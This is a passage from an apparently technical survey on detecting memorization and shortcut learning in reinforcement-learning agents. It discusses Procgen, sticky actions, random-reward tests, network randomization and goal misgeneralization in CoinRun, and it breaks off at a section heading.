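Cobbe, Hesse, Hilton and Schulman then made CoinRun the first of 16 games in Procgen, a suite they released in 2019. The player finds colored keys to open the locks guarding a gem in *Heist*, digs for diamonds under falling boulders in *Miner*, and shoots at enemies while dodging their fire in *StarPilot*. All the games use the same image size and the same set of 15 actions, so one network design can learn any of them. The generators vary layouts, backgrounds, the look of objects, and where and when enemies appear.

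For each game, the researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Testing every set size takes too much compute for routine use, so the researchers recommended training on 500 levels at the hard setting, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps at the easy one.

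The researchers also ran an experiment that imitated training on Atari. Every episode began on the same first level and continued through the others in a fixed order until the agent failed. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels and their scores rose during training. The researchers then stopped training the agents and tested them on levels in random order, which showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

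Agents in this experiment rarely got past the twentieth level, so they trained on about 20 levels at most. The results for small training sets already suggest that agents trained on so few levels will do badly on new ones. The experiment adds that this weakness doesn't show in the training scores. The researchers write of "an illusion of meaningful progress", and someone who saw only those scores would conclude that the agent was learning to play.

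### Why a larger set can raise the training score

In image classification, a model usually fits its training examples less well as their number grows. The small network's training scores on CoinRun follow this pattern at first, falling from 99.5 percent with 100 levels to 88.9 percent with 8,000. But in many Procgen games, the training score rises again once the training set is large enough.

In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant of CoinRun in which the character must collect several coins scattered over platforms, agents trained for two billion steps. As the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,600 to an unlimited supply, their average return on training levels fell from 14.0 to 10.4 and then rose to 16.0, while their return on new levels rose from 2.2 to 8.9 to 15.9.

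Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A large set of generated levels contains many easy ones, where an agent can pick up a skill and use it on harder levels that it could not have learned from scratch. This works only if the agent generalizes from one training level to another, so a rising training score is a sign of some generalization. The agent trained on 100 levels presumably did well by learning them individually. 1,600 levels may have been too many for that but too few to teach the general skill fully.

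An agent may learn nothing without easy levels. The Procgen paper reports an experiment that used one difficult level from each of eight games. An agent that acts at random almost never reaches a reward on these levels. After 200 million steps of training on one such level alone, the standard agent still had an average return of 0 in all eight games.

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, used an explicit curriculum. Their level generators have a difficulty setting between 0 and 1, which starts at 0, rises by 0.01 after each win and falls by 0.01 after each loss. In *Frogs*, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents trained this way won 57 percent of new levels at the highest difficulty, while agents trained at that difficulty from the start won none. But the method failed in *Boulderdash*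 because the agents kept dying and the difficulty never rose above 0.2.

Training scores are hard to compare between agents trained on different sets of levels. In CoinRun-Platforms, the agent trained on 100 levels had a higher training score than the agent trained on 1,600, but on new levels it scored only a quarter as much as the other agent.

### What the generator never varies

Justesen and colleagues also trained agents on a collection of simple games, each with five levels designed by people. In *Zelda*, the player has to fetch a key and leave through a door without getting killed. Agents trained only on level 0 scored 6.97 of a possible 8 on that level. On the other four they scored −0.45, −0.53, 0.07 and −0.58, while an agent that pressed buttons at random scored 0.17, −0.11, −0.07 and 0.18. The trained agents did worse than random play on three of these four levels. Agents trained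 only on level 4 did worse than random play on two of the other four. Most of these differences are small, but skill on one level almost certainly did not carry over to the others. Agents trained on four of the levels scored 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth.

Training on generated levels helped, but the agents' performance on human-designed levels varied by game. In *Frogs*, the agents that won 57 percent of difficult generated levels won none of the five human-designed levels. One of these has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. Justesen and colleagues are unsure why the agents failed on the other four. In *Solarfox*, agents trained on difficult generated levels did about as well on human-designed ones, but this result comes from a single training run.

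The Boulderdash results are harder to interpret. The researchers compressed the layout of each level to two numbers and plotted 1,000 generated levels alongside the human-designed ones. The human-designed levels all lay far from the generated ones, yet agents trained on difficult generated levels scored between 5.1 and 10.3 on the human-designed levels, while random play scored between 0.7 and 3.5. The similarity between two sets of levels is evidently a poor guide to whether skill carries over from one to the other.

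*Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the generator more cleanly, in an experiment that trained simulated robots to reach a goal using a laser scanner. The maps came from four generators: one scatters obstacles in open space, one builds mazes, one connects random points by corridors, and one assembles maps from tiles. Four policies trained on one generator each, and a fifth trained on all four. The researchers generated fresh maps throughout training, so the policies had little opportunity to memorize individual maps. They then tested every policy on 1,000 separate maps from each generator. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the robot reached the goal, averaged over three training runs.

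| Trained on | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Corridors | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| Corridors | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

An ordinary test on held-out levels would have compared the first policy's performance on its training maps with its performance on new maps from the same generator. The policy would have passed with 99.5 percent. In mazes, however, it drove straight toward the goal and hit a wall in 96.7 percent of runs. Driving straight toward the goal had almost always worked in open space with scattered obstacles.

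The policy trained on all four generators did well on all four, but the simulated tests don't show how it would do on a fifth. On a real robot, it crossed a cluttered arena with kinds of obstacles it hadn't met in training, but in a maze-like layout it drove into the same dead end twice and failed. Its trouble with mazes was partly due to missing information. In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues gave a policy the directions of the next few steps along a planned route, and its success in mazes rose from 70.3 to 98.8 percent.

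When one generator produces both the training and test levels, the two sets differ only in which instances they contain. If the agent's score drops on the test levels by more than chance would explain, it must have depended on particular training instances. But the test can't detect reliance on anything that is the same in every level. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that runs right and an agent that looks for the coin get the same score on every level. Other researchers later distinguished the two by moving the coin. Tests that use generated tasks for language-model agents likewise can't detect reliance on anything the task templates hold fixed.

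Kirk and colleagues criticize benchmarks that rely on seeds alone for a related reason. A new seed changes many things at once, and the researcher can't choose which, so she can't, for example, train on short levels and test on long ones. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining procedural generation with settings that the researcher controls. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a more recent paper on choosing training levels, describes each level of Procgen's *Leaper* by the top speed of the cars, the top speed of the logs, and the number of road and water lanes. With control over these settings, a researcher could test the agent on faster cars than it saw in training.

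### Small gaps between poor scores

Procgen's designers noticed that the gap in some games was small only because agents played badly on both sets of levels. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) examines this problem by measuring the score of random play on the same levels. Keshari trained agents on 200 easy levels in eight of the games for 8 million steps, about a third of the recommended amount, and tested them on 100 held-out levels.

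In CoinRun the gap between scores on training levels and new levels was only 0.02 points out of 10, but this is not evidence of good generalization because the agents played poorly on both. They scored 5.72 on new levels, compared with 3.28 for random play and about 5 for an agent that cannot see the screen. In StarPilot the gap was about 0 after 8 million steps and 2.1 in longer runs of 25 million. The agents with the larger gap were much better players, scoring about 28 on new levels compared with about 18 for the others.

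The gap in Heist was an unremarkable 1.54 after 8 million steps. Each level gives a score of 10 or nothing, so the average score shows the share of levels solved. The agents solved 29 percent of new levels and random play solved 32 percent, a difference within the range of chance. In the longer runs, the agents solved 69 percent of their training levels but still only 30 percent of new ones, so their success in training did not measurably carry over. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the two sets of runs differ in more than the amount of training.

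Keshari also found that a frozen agent's behavior depends on how the tester chooses its actions. The tester can either sample each action from the network's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the same frozen agents scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. One possible reason, which Keshari did not confirm, is that an agent that always takes the most probable action can repeat a failing move until time runs out, whereas random play eventually does something else. Keshari also examined the published evaluation programs of twelve earlier projects and found that eleven test on held-out levels. All eleven sample actions for agents of this type, nine of them without an explicit choice at the point where the test runs.

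These results come from one researcher, who used one learning algorithm and trained his agents less than usual. But the Heist result doesn't seem specific to his setup. By his reading of the curves in the original Procgen paper, the agents there also ended up scoring close to random play on new Heist levels.

### Where agents stand now

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a 2020 competition on the 16 Procgen games and four new ones that participants couldn't see in advance. Agents trained for 8 million steps on each game and then played 1,000 randomly drawn levels. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to an agent that can't see the screen and 1 to the best achievable play. The winning team scored 0.61 when its agents trained on 200 levels and 0.77 when they had unlimited levels. The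 organizers' baseline scored 0.20 and 0.37, respectively.

Training on only 200 levels lowered the winner's score by 0.16 and the baseline's by 0.17, though the winner's agents played three times as well. The team that ranked second with 200 levels was seventh with unlimited levels, and the team that ranked second with unlimited levels was eighth with 200. Learning a game quickly and learning it from few levels are evidently somewhat different abilities.

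Researchers still use the protocol of 200 easy training levels, for instance in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies it to agents that learn from recordings instead of by playing. It trains them on a million recorded steps per game from 200 levels and tests them on new levels. It uses games including CoinRun, Ninja and Maze, partly because earlier methods that learned from recordings had done poorly on them.

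The Procgen games Maze and Heist have been especially difficult; until recently, agents did only slightly better in them than a random walk, according to *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025). The paper reports better results on unseen levels from agents that imitate "blindfolded" players, who have less information about the task. These agents learned from 4,000 demonstrations on 200 levels. Several years after Procgen's release, some of its games can still distinguish agents that have learned the game from agents that have learned only their training levels. The agents tested on Procgen are mostly small networks trained from scratch on deliberately few levels, so their scores are weak evidence about large models already trained on other data.

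Procgen also has many successors. *DiscoGen* (2026) lists generated environments ranging from simple grids to simulated physics and three-dimensional worlds. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* tests a simulated two-legged robot on 1,000 random terrains, many of which remain unsolved. Procgen's designers believe more than 99 percent of their levels are solvable, but random terrains may include some that no robot could cross. A low score on those would not show that an agent had failed to generalize.

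## Why noise added to familiar levels misses memorization

The Atari games came without a level generator, so researchers had no ready supply of new levels for testing agents. They tried an easier method, which was to test agents on the game they had trained on with some randomness added. They expected an agent that had memorized the game to fail and a skilled one to cope. This method detects an agent that has stored a list of moves, but it largely misses the other ways a neural network can memorize a level.

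### The Brute and sticky actions

The Brute is an algorithm designed to exploit the determinism of the original Arcade Learning Environment. It learns nothing about what the screen shows, but treats the entire history of an episode as its state and keeps every history it has met in a tree. At each point in the tree, it records the actions it has tried, where they led and the rewards they brought. One try per action is enough, because a second would have the same result. The Brute works backward through the tree to find the best line of play so far, then follows it, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one.

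According to Machado and colleagues, a 2015 study reported that the Brute outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. When they ran the Brute on five games with a different protocol, it beat two learning methods in Asterix and Space Invaders and lost to both in the other three.

Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At each step, the game ignores the agent's new action with probability ς and executes the previous one again:

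$$
A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}
$$

Here a_t is the action the agent chooses at step t and A_t is the one the game executes. Machado and colleagues set ς to 0.25. If a stored sequence of actions switches from one action to another 20 times, the probability that every switch happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. So in nearly every episode, the game soon departs from the stored game, and the remaining actions no longer fit the situation.

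The table gives average scores with and without sticky actions after 50 million frames of training. DQN is a deep neural network that learns to play from the screen image.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
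| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Under sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's hardly changed. A third method, which uses hand-designed features of the screen, lost at most a fifth of its score. These scores come from the end of training, and the agents tested with sticky actions had also trained with them. The experiment therefore shows that the Brute can't learn a noisy game, but not what happens when a tester adds noise to a frozen network that trained without it.

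Before sticky actions, researchers often used *random starts*, in which the agent begins the test after a random number of idle steps or from some point in a recorded human game. Machado and colleagues object that the game is still deterministic after the start, so methods like the Brute continue to do well. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect. Sticky actions soon became a common default. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) made them standard in *Dopamine*, a software package for this research, and found that sticky actions usually lowered scores but left Rainbow, an improved successor of DQN, ahead of DQN.

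### Identical training scores

Testing whether noise also exposes deep networks that have memorized their levels requires a game with both familiar and new levels. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) built a maze game for this purpose in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest version is an empty room of 9 by 9 cells. Two harder versions are 13 by 13 cells, one with eight scattered obstacles and the other with walls that form tunnels. The agent sees the whole maze. It earns 1 for each of two diamonds and 0.1 for a key, which ends the episode. It loses 1 for each of two harmful objects, 1 for running out of time after 200 steps, and 0.01 for walking into a wall. The best possible score is therefore 2.1 in every maze.

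The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels. Throughout training, a separate copy of the agent played new levels that were not used for learning. The best agents reached the maximum training score in all three versions of the game and with every number of training levels, but their scores on new levels differed widely. In the empty room, agents trained on 10 levels scored −0.1 on new ones, and agents trained on 10,000 scored 2.1.

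### The random-reward test

An agent can obviously memorize 10 levels, but it is less obvious that it could reach a high score on 1,000 levels from memory alone. Zhang and colleagues checked this with a *random-reward test*. They generated the training mazes as before, then flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability p, so a diamond might now give a reward of −1 and a harmful object +1. Each level's seed also fixed its flips, so the same objects were good or bad every time an agent returned to that level. They rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1 and discarded any draw that made every object harmful. After training, they tested the agents on new levels with the ordinary rewards.

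At p = 0.5, neither an object's appearance nor the maze layout predicts the object's reward, so no general rule can tell the agent which objects to collect in a particular level. The agent can find out only by collecting them there during training, and it can use the result later only if it recognizes the level. Otherwise, a diamond is about as likely to lower its score as to raise it. A training score near 2.1 therefore requires memorization. It also requires finding a way to the objects, a skill the agent can use in any maze.

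The table gives scores in the empty room for agents with a convolutional network. Each is the average of the three best of 20 training runs, ranked by training score.

| Training levels | Ordinary rewards, training levels | Ordinary rewards, new levels | Random rewards (p = 0.5), training levels | Random rewards (p = 0.5), new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
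| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With 1,000 levels, agents trained on ordinary rewards scored 2.1 in training, and agents trained on random rewards scored 2.0. On new levels, the first group scored 2.0 and the second −0.1, a difference that could not be seen from the training scores. The networks began to run out of capacity to memorize random rewards only at 10,000 levels, and even then they scored far higher in training than on new levels.

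With less randomness, agents both learn the general rule and memorize exceptions. At p = 0.2, collecting diamonds is still the right choice about four times in five, so the rule is worth learning. Agents trained on 1,000 such levels scored 2.0 in training, which means they had also memorized most of the exceptions. On new levels with ordinary rewards, they scored 1.1.

The random-reward test measures how much a network *can* memorize, but an agent may not use that capacity when it has a rule available. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger convolutional networks, which fitted 10,000 random levels better than the original networks did (1.6 against 1.2). On new levels with ordinary rewards, the larger networks scored 2.1, as the original ones did. Fully connected networks, which treat every position in the image separately, fitted the random levels slightly better than the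 original convolutional networks but did worse on new ordinary levels (1.9 against 2.1). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how well the network matches the task. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, and in the ordinary game a diamond is worth the same wherever it lies.

### Random rewards in continuous control

Results from other tasks show that the capacity to memorize has limits. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, ran a version of the test on tasks with continuous states, such as Thrower, in which a simulated arm throws a ball into a goal box. The seed determines the box's position. They divided the range of states into three regions and, with some probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1. Each seed had its own fixed multipliers.

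Agents trained on a single seed easily memorized the random rewards. Agents trained on 100 seeds found this much harder and learned mainly from what remained of the true reward. In a similar test on balancing a pole on a cart, agents trained on 100 seeds also followed the true reward, but their performance collapsed when the researchers randomized the rewards in every region.

The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the pole task. Its ordinary reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, so any policy that prolongs the episode to collect more positive reward will also balance the pole. A good score on the original task therefore doesn't show that an agent trained on random rewards ignored the randomness.

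Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also built a task in which the agent uncovers a hidden picture of a handwritten digit piece by piece and then names the digit. When they assigned the correct answers at random, agents still memorized all 10,000 training pictures, but only with a larger network. A random-reward test result therefore applies only to the network, task and training set that were tested. An agent failed to memorize 100 random seeds of Thrower, but that does not show that a larger network would also fail, or that the same network would fail on another task.

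### Noise as a test

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether noise exposes memorization in the maze agents, which they had trained without noise. They froze the agents and ran them on their training levels with sticky actions, random starting positions, or both. In the empty room, agents that did badly on new levels, including those trained on random rewards, still scored high under all of these conditions. The noisy tests therefore did not reveal that these agents had memorized their training levels.

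To see why, the researchers looked at individual episodes of an agent trained on 10 tunnel mazes. On a new maze, it stayed near its starting point until time ran out. On a training maze, sticky actions knocked it off its path several times, but it stepped back and still collected both diamonds. When the researchers started it from a distant cell of the same maze, it spent all 200 steps in one corner, mostly walking into walls.

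Zhang and colleagues describe what this agent had stored as a "soft" lookup table. The Brute stores a list of moves that is right only if every earlier move went as planned. The network instead chooses each move from the current image, so it can continue from any position where it has learned the right move. That probably includes cells close to its usual route, because the agent samples its moves from probabilities and so had already strayed a little in training and learned to recover. A network also tends to respond similarly to similar images. A sticky action shifts the agent by a cell or so, which leaves it among familiar states, but a random start can put it somewhere it has never been.

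Another agent had trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards, so it had to memorize which objects were good in each level. In the episodes shown, it still found its way from a random start without trouble, because practising on so many mazes had taught it to navigate. The random start did not change which objects were good, so the agent recognized the level, recalled the good objects and walked to them.

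These episodes are illustrations from mazes that Zhang and colleagues say they considered representative, but the averages support the same conclusion. The researchers tried every degree of stickiness up to nearly 1, in two variants. In the standard variant, the game may execute the action the agent *chose* one step earlier. Even at a stickiness of 0.99, the agent trained on 10 tunnel mazes collected everything in one episode, because the noise amounted to little more than a constant delay of one step. In the other variant, the game may repeat the action it last *executed*. At 0.99, the game hardly ever leaves the initial action, "stay", so all agents failed. The scores did not separate agents trained on 10 levels from agents trained on 10,000 in either variant.

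When an agent has trained on enough ordinary levels, its score on noisy training levels comes close to its score on new ones. This took 100 levels in the empty room but more than 1,000 in the tunnels. A tester can't know whether an agent has trained on enough levels without running it on new ones, and once she has done that, she no longer needs the noisy score.

A drop in score under noise is equally hard to interpret, because noise also hurts skilled agents. In one episode, a sticky action pushed the agent trained on 10,000 mazes into a harmful object, and it lost a full point. The agent trained on 10 mazes had a nearly perfect score on the same maze under the same noise. In Thrower, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau added random errors to what frozen agents observed. At the highest noise level, the score of agents trained on a single seed fell from −99.1 to −114.8, and that of agents trained on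 100 seeds fell from −49.8 to −93.7. The better agents lost almost three times as many points, partly because they started with higher scores, so judging by the size of the drop would wrongly identify them as the ones that had memorized.

### Noise as a training aid

Results from CoinRun, the platform game with generated levels, seem to conflict with this. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels for 512 million steps, twice as long as in their main experiment, because learning was slower with noise. In one version, the game had a small probability at each step of replacing the agent's action with a random one. In another, the researchers raised the *entropy bonus*, an extra reward in training for keeping the probabilities of different actions spread out. The two methods improved performance on new levels by similar amounts, and by more than any of the techniques borrowed from image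 classification. The researchers had little success combining the two methods with those techniques, and couldn't identify why.

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. In the CoinRun experiment, Cobbe and colleagues added noise during training and measured its effect on held-out levels. In the mazes, the failure that matters most for testing is that noise added after training, on familiar levels, did not reveal memorization. The CoinRun experiment did not test this, so it provides no evidence that noise can detect memorization.

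Zhang and colleagues also added noise during training. On ordinary mazes, random starts raised scores on new levels slightly, a smaller gain than in CoinRun. Their conclusion that noise does not prevent overfitting rests largely on the random-reward mazes, where agents trained with noise still fitted the training levels almost perfectly. But at p = 0.5, agents can learn which objects to collect in these mazes only by memorizing each level. Noise might favor a general skill over memorization without making memorization impossible, and this may have happened in CoinRun, where agents could earn the reward either way. A jump memorized for an exact step is less useful if the game sometimes replaces it with another action, while an agent that reacts to what it sees can adjust.

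Other work supports the benefit in training, though not this particular explanation. *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* (2019) reports that random or sticky actions brought the direction of policy updates closer to the true one and lowered the loss on test data. In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), product-recommendation agents trained without an entropy bonus overfitted to certain products, and the gap between their performance on training products and unseen ones widened.

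The studies differ in too many other ways to say how much noise should help in a given game. CoinRun used random actions and the mazes used sticky ones, and the networks and learning algorithms also differed. Both sets of agents already had some entropy bonus, so the CoinRun result shows the effect of raising a bonus that had been too small. Cobbe and colleagues expect the benefit to vary between games and to be smaller where the game is already highly random.

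### Disturbed versions of public tasks

If a public benchmark task was in a language model's training text, it is like a training level for a maze agent. Rerunning the task with small disturbances, such as an irrelevant extra file or a command that fails at random and has to be repeated, is like the maze experiment with sticky actions.

Suppose the model's training text contained the corrected rounding function from the `billing` project. If the first attempt to list the files fails, the agent lists them again, opens the right one and writes the function from memory. The failure doesn't affect what the model memorized. Such disturbances would expose an agent that replays a fixed list of commands, but a language-model agent chooses each command after reading the result of the previous one, so it can recover as the maze agents did.

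Like the Procgen agents, the maze agents were small networks, so they are weak evidence about how language models store solutions. But the objection doesn't depend on that, because a good score on a disturbed task is evidence of skill only if memorization would have failed there, and the maze agents show that memorization can succeed. The score does measure how well the agent copes with failing commands and clutter, which is useful to know before anyone relies on the agent.

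To find out whether the agent depends on a stored solution, the tester has to change something that solution depends on. She could change the rounding rule in the task description so that the published correction is wrong, and update the check to match. An agent that still writes the old function will then fail, however well it handles interruptions.

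## Recolored, simplified and rearranged games

Testing an agent on new levels from the same generator can't reveal that it relies on something the generator never varies, and adding noise to familiar levels leaves most memorized behavior intact. To detect such reliance, researchers have to guess what the agent depends on and change it. They have done this by changing the look of a known game, moving the reward away from its usual place, and making the game easier.

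### New backgrounds for one familiar level

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, trained agents on a single level of CoinRun for 100 million steps, then changed only the style of the background. The standard agent solved the level every time with the original background and 34.6 percent of the time with new ones.

The test is fair because the background doesn't affect the best move. The layout also stayed the same, so an agent replaying a stored list of moves would have passed. The failure therefore shows that this agent chose its moves from the whole image, including the background. Like the maze agents in the noise experiments, it seems to have memorized which move goes with which picture, and a new background changed every picture.

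A high score on this test would not have shown skill at CoinRun either, because an agent could ignore the background, recognize its place in the level by the shape of the ground, and recall the right jump. Testing the agent on held-out levels, rather than on new backgrounds, would reveal that it had memorized the levels.

Lee and colleagues also ran a larger experiment that changed layout and appearance together. They trained agents on 500 levels that used half of the game's visual themes and tested them on 1,000 other levels that used the remaining half. An agent trained with colored rectangles over parts of the image, a method that Cobbe and colleagues had found helpful, solved 39.8 percent of the test levels. Because the failures could have come from the new layouts or the new themes, the researchers also trained agents on the same layouts with the test themes. The performance gap between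 the two sets of agents measures the effect of appearance.

### Training against random colors

The method that gives the paper its title places a small, randomly initialized convolutional layer between the game and the agent. Write s for the image, φ for the parameters of the random layer, and f for the layer itself. The agent trains on

$$
\hat{s} = f(s;\phi)
$$

instead of s, and the program draws a new φ at every training iteration. The resulting images have strange colors and textures, but objects keep their places. Since the same move earns the same reward under every φ, a policy that depends on one particular shade of sky does badly. With probability 0.1 the program skips the layer and uses the ordinary image, because training only on distorted images can be too hard.

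A second part of the method compares the network's internal response to the distorted image with its response to the clean one. If h is the output of the last layer before the network chooses an action, training also reduces

$$
\lVert h(f(s;\phi)) - h(s) \rVert^2 ,
$$

which pushes the network to process both images alike. During testing, the program draws ten random layers, computes the action probabilities for each distorted image, and averages them.

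The table gives the percentage of successes in the one-level experiment, averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | Original background | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 34.6 |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | 100 | 25.3 |
| Turning the image gray | 100 | 26.9 |
| Covering parts of the image | 100 | 41.9 |
| Varying brightness, contrast and saturation | 100 | 43.1 |
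| Random layer | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Random layer and matched responses | 100 | 78.1 |

In the larger experiment with 500 levels, the full method raised success from 39.8 to 58.7 percent. It also did better than training the agent on more variety. Agents collected objects for points in a three-dimensional maze with a fixed layout and were then tested with new wall and floor styles. Standard agents scored 55 after training with one style and 218 after training with 16, while an agent with the random layer scored 358 after training with one.

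These gains depend on a judgment that color and texture don't matter. Lee and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs in which every dog was bright and every cat was dark, then tested them on photographs in which this was reversed. An ordinary classifier labeled 95.0 percent of the training photographs correctly but only 40.3 percent of the test photographs, which is worse than guessing. With the random layer, it reached 84.4 percent on the test photographs. But the training photographs alone don't determine whether the labels refer to the animal or to the brightness. If the goal had been to sort bright photographs from dark ones, the random layer would have made the classifier worse at the task.

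A game in which red gems give a reward and blue ones don't has the same problem. A random layer usually keeps two colors distinct within one image, but it changes how each looks from one iteration to the next. An agent could presumably still learn to match a key to a lock of the same color, because both change together, but it would have difficulty learning to collect red gems in particular. A metamorphic test that requires equal success after recoloring also assumes that color doesn't matter, so the tester has to check that no color in the task carries information.

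### A coin that was always on the right

Every CoinRun level has its coin at the right-hand end, so testing on new seeds, however many, cannot distinguish an agent that looks for the coin from one that runs right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

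Memorized levels can't explain this result, since the agents handled new layouts. They had learned a shortcut, relying on a cue that accompanied success in training but wasn't the point of the task. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* and contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck, dies or acts at random.

They also give a formal criterion. It compares two explanations of an observed path τ through the environment. According to one, the path comes from a system that tries to maximize some reward function R, and according to the other, from a "device" d, a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. Each explanation gives τ a probability, averaged over all the candidates:

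$$
p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).
$$

Here η is each candidate's weight before the path is observed. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test environment and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the reward-maximizing explanation.

The researchers computed both quantities in a small grid, using four kinds of scripted paths. A path that led straight to the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the reward-maximizing explanation and 30 under the device explanation. A lower number means a more probable path, so the criterion correctly classed it as goal-directed. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route, the values were 72 and 69, which favors the device explanation. The scripts were written to imitate the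 two failures, so these results show that the criterion can separate clear cases. The computation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and for CoinRun the researchers judged by watching what the agents did.

### Finding out which cue the agent used

The CoinRun agents may have learned to run to the right, or to run to the end wall, where the coin always lay. To test which, Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which an agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right.

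The agents also had a *critic*, a second output that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them in 950 images. The policy and the critic shared most of one network and trained on the same levels, but they came to depend on different cues.

Going to the coin is optimal wherever the coin is, so the test satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality. But as with the panel whose labeled button was always on the left, a failure shows only which of two equally rewarded rules the agent learned, not that it could not learn the other.

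When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often. Placing it at random in more levels increased this further.

Moving the goal only within a limited region was less effective. In a maze game, the agent controlled a mouse whose cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and afterward the mouse ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that when the region is small, heading for the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese, so training penalizes the shortcut only slightly. In the CoinRun experiment, the few randomly placed coins could be far from the end of the level, and an agent that ran past them earned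 nothing.

Some of the tests in the paper have no correct answer. One maze agent learned to reach a yellow line and was then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases. Color and shape had always gone together in training, so either choice was consistent with its training. The result shows that this network and learning algorithm favored color, but it would be wrong to count the choice as an error.

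In another maze, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

### Getting the coin by accident

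In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on the game of the same name with the coin on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. Someone who saw only that number might conclude that the agent had partly learned to look for coins.

Armstrong and colleagues compared the agent with a policy that ignores its observations and repeatedly chooses at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. This policy got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels. Moving right is therefore enough to explain most of the standard agent's successes, because the coin often lies on the way. The standard agent did 3.63 points better, which is too large a difference to be chance with so many levels. However, a trained agent also avoids monsters and lava, which could explain the difference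 because it gets further and passes more coins. In one level shown in the paper, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

The best control would be a policy that avoids obstacles as well as the trained agent but can't see the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated a similar baseline by computing how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would run into it. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than such a policy would, even when training had always placed it at the end. Both teams agree that the standard agent mostly ignores coins, but they used different baselines, so it is unclear whether the agent is slightly drawn to them.

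In the same experiment, Armstrong and colleagues' own agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. It first explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving rewards. An algorithm then proposed two reward functions that both fitted the original training, roughly "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". A person chose the second, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins. Because of this extra training, its score isn't comparable with a test of what the standard agent had already learned. The algorithm is proprietary, and the lead researcher works for the company that sells it. Still, the experiment shows that one bit of information about the intended goal can help a lot when the original training fits two possible goals.

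### Atari games with edited memory

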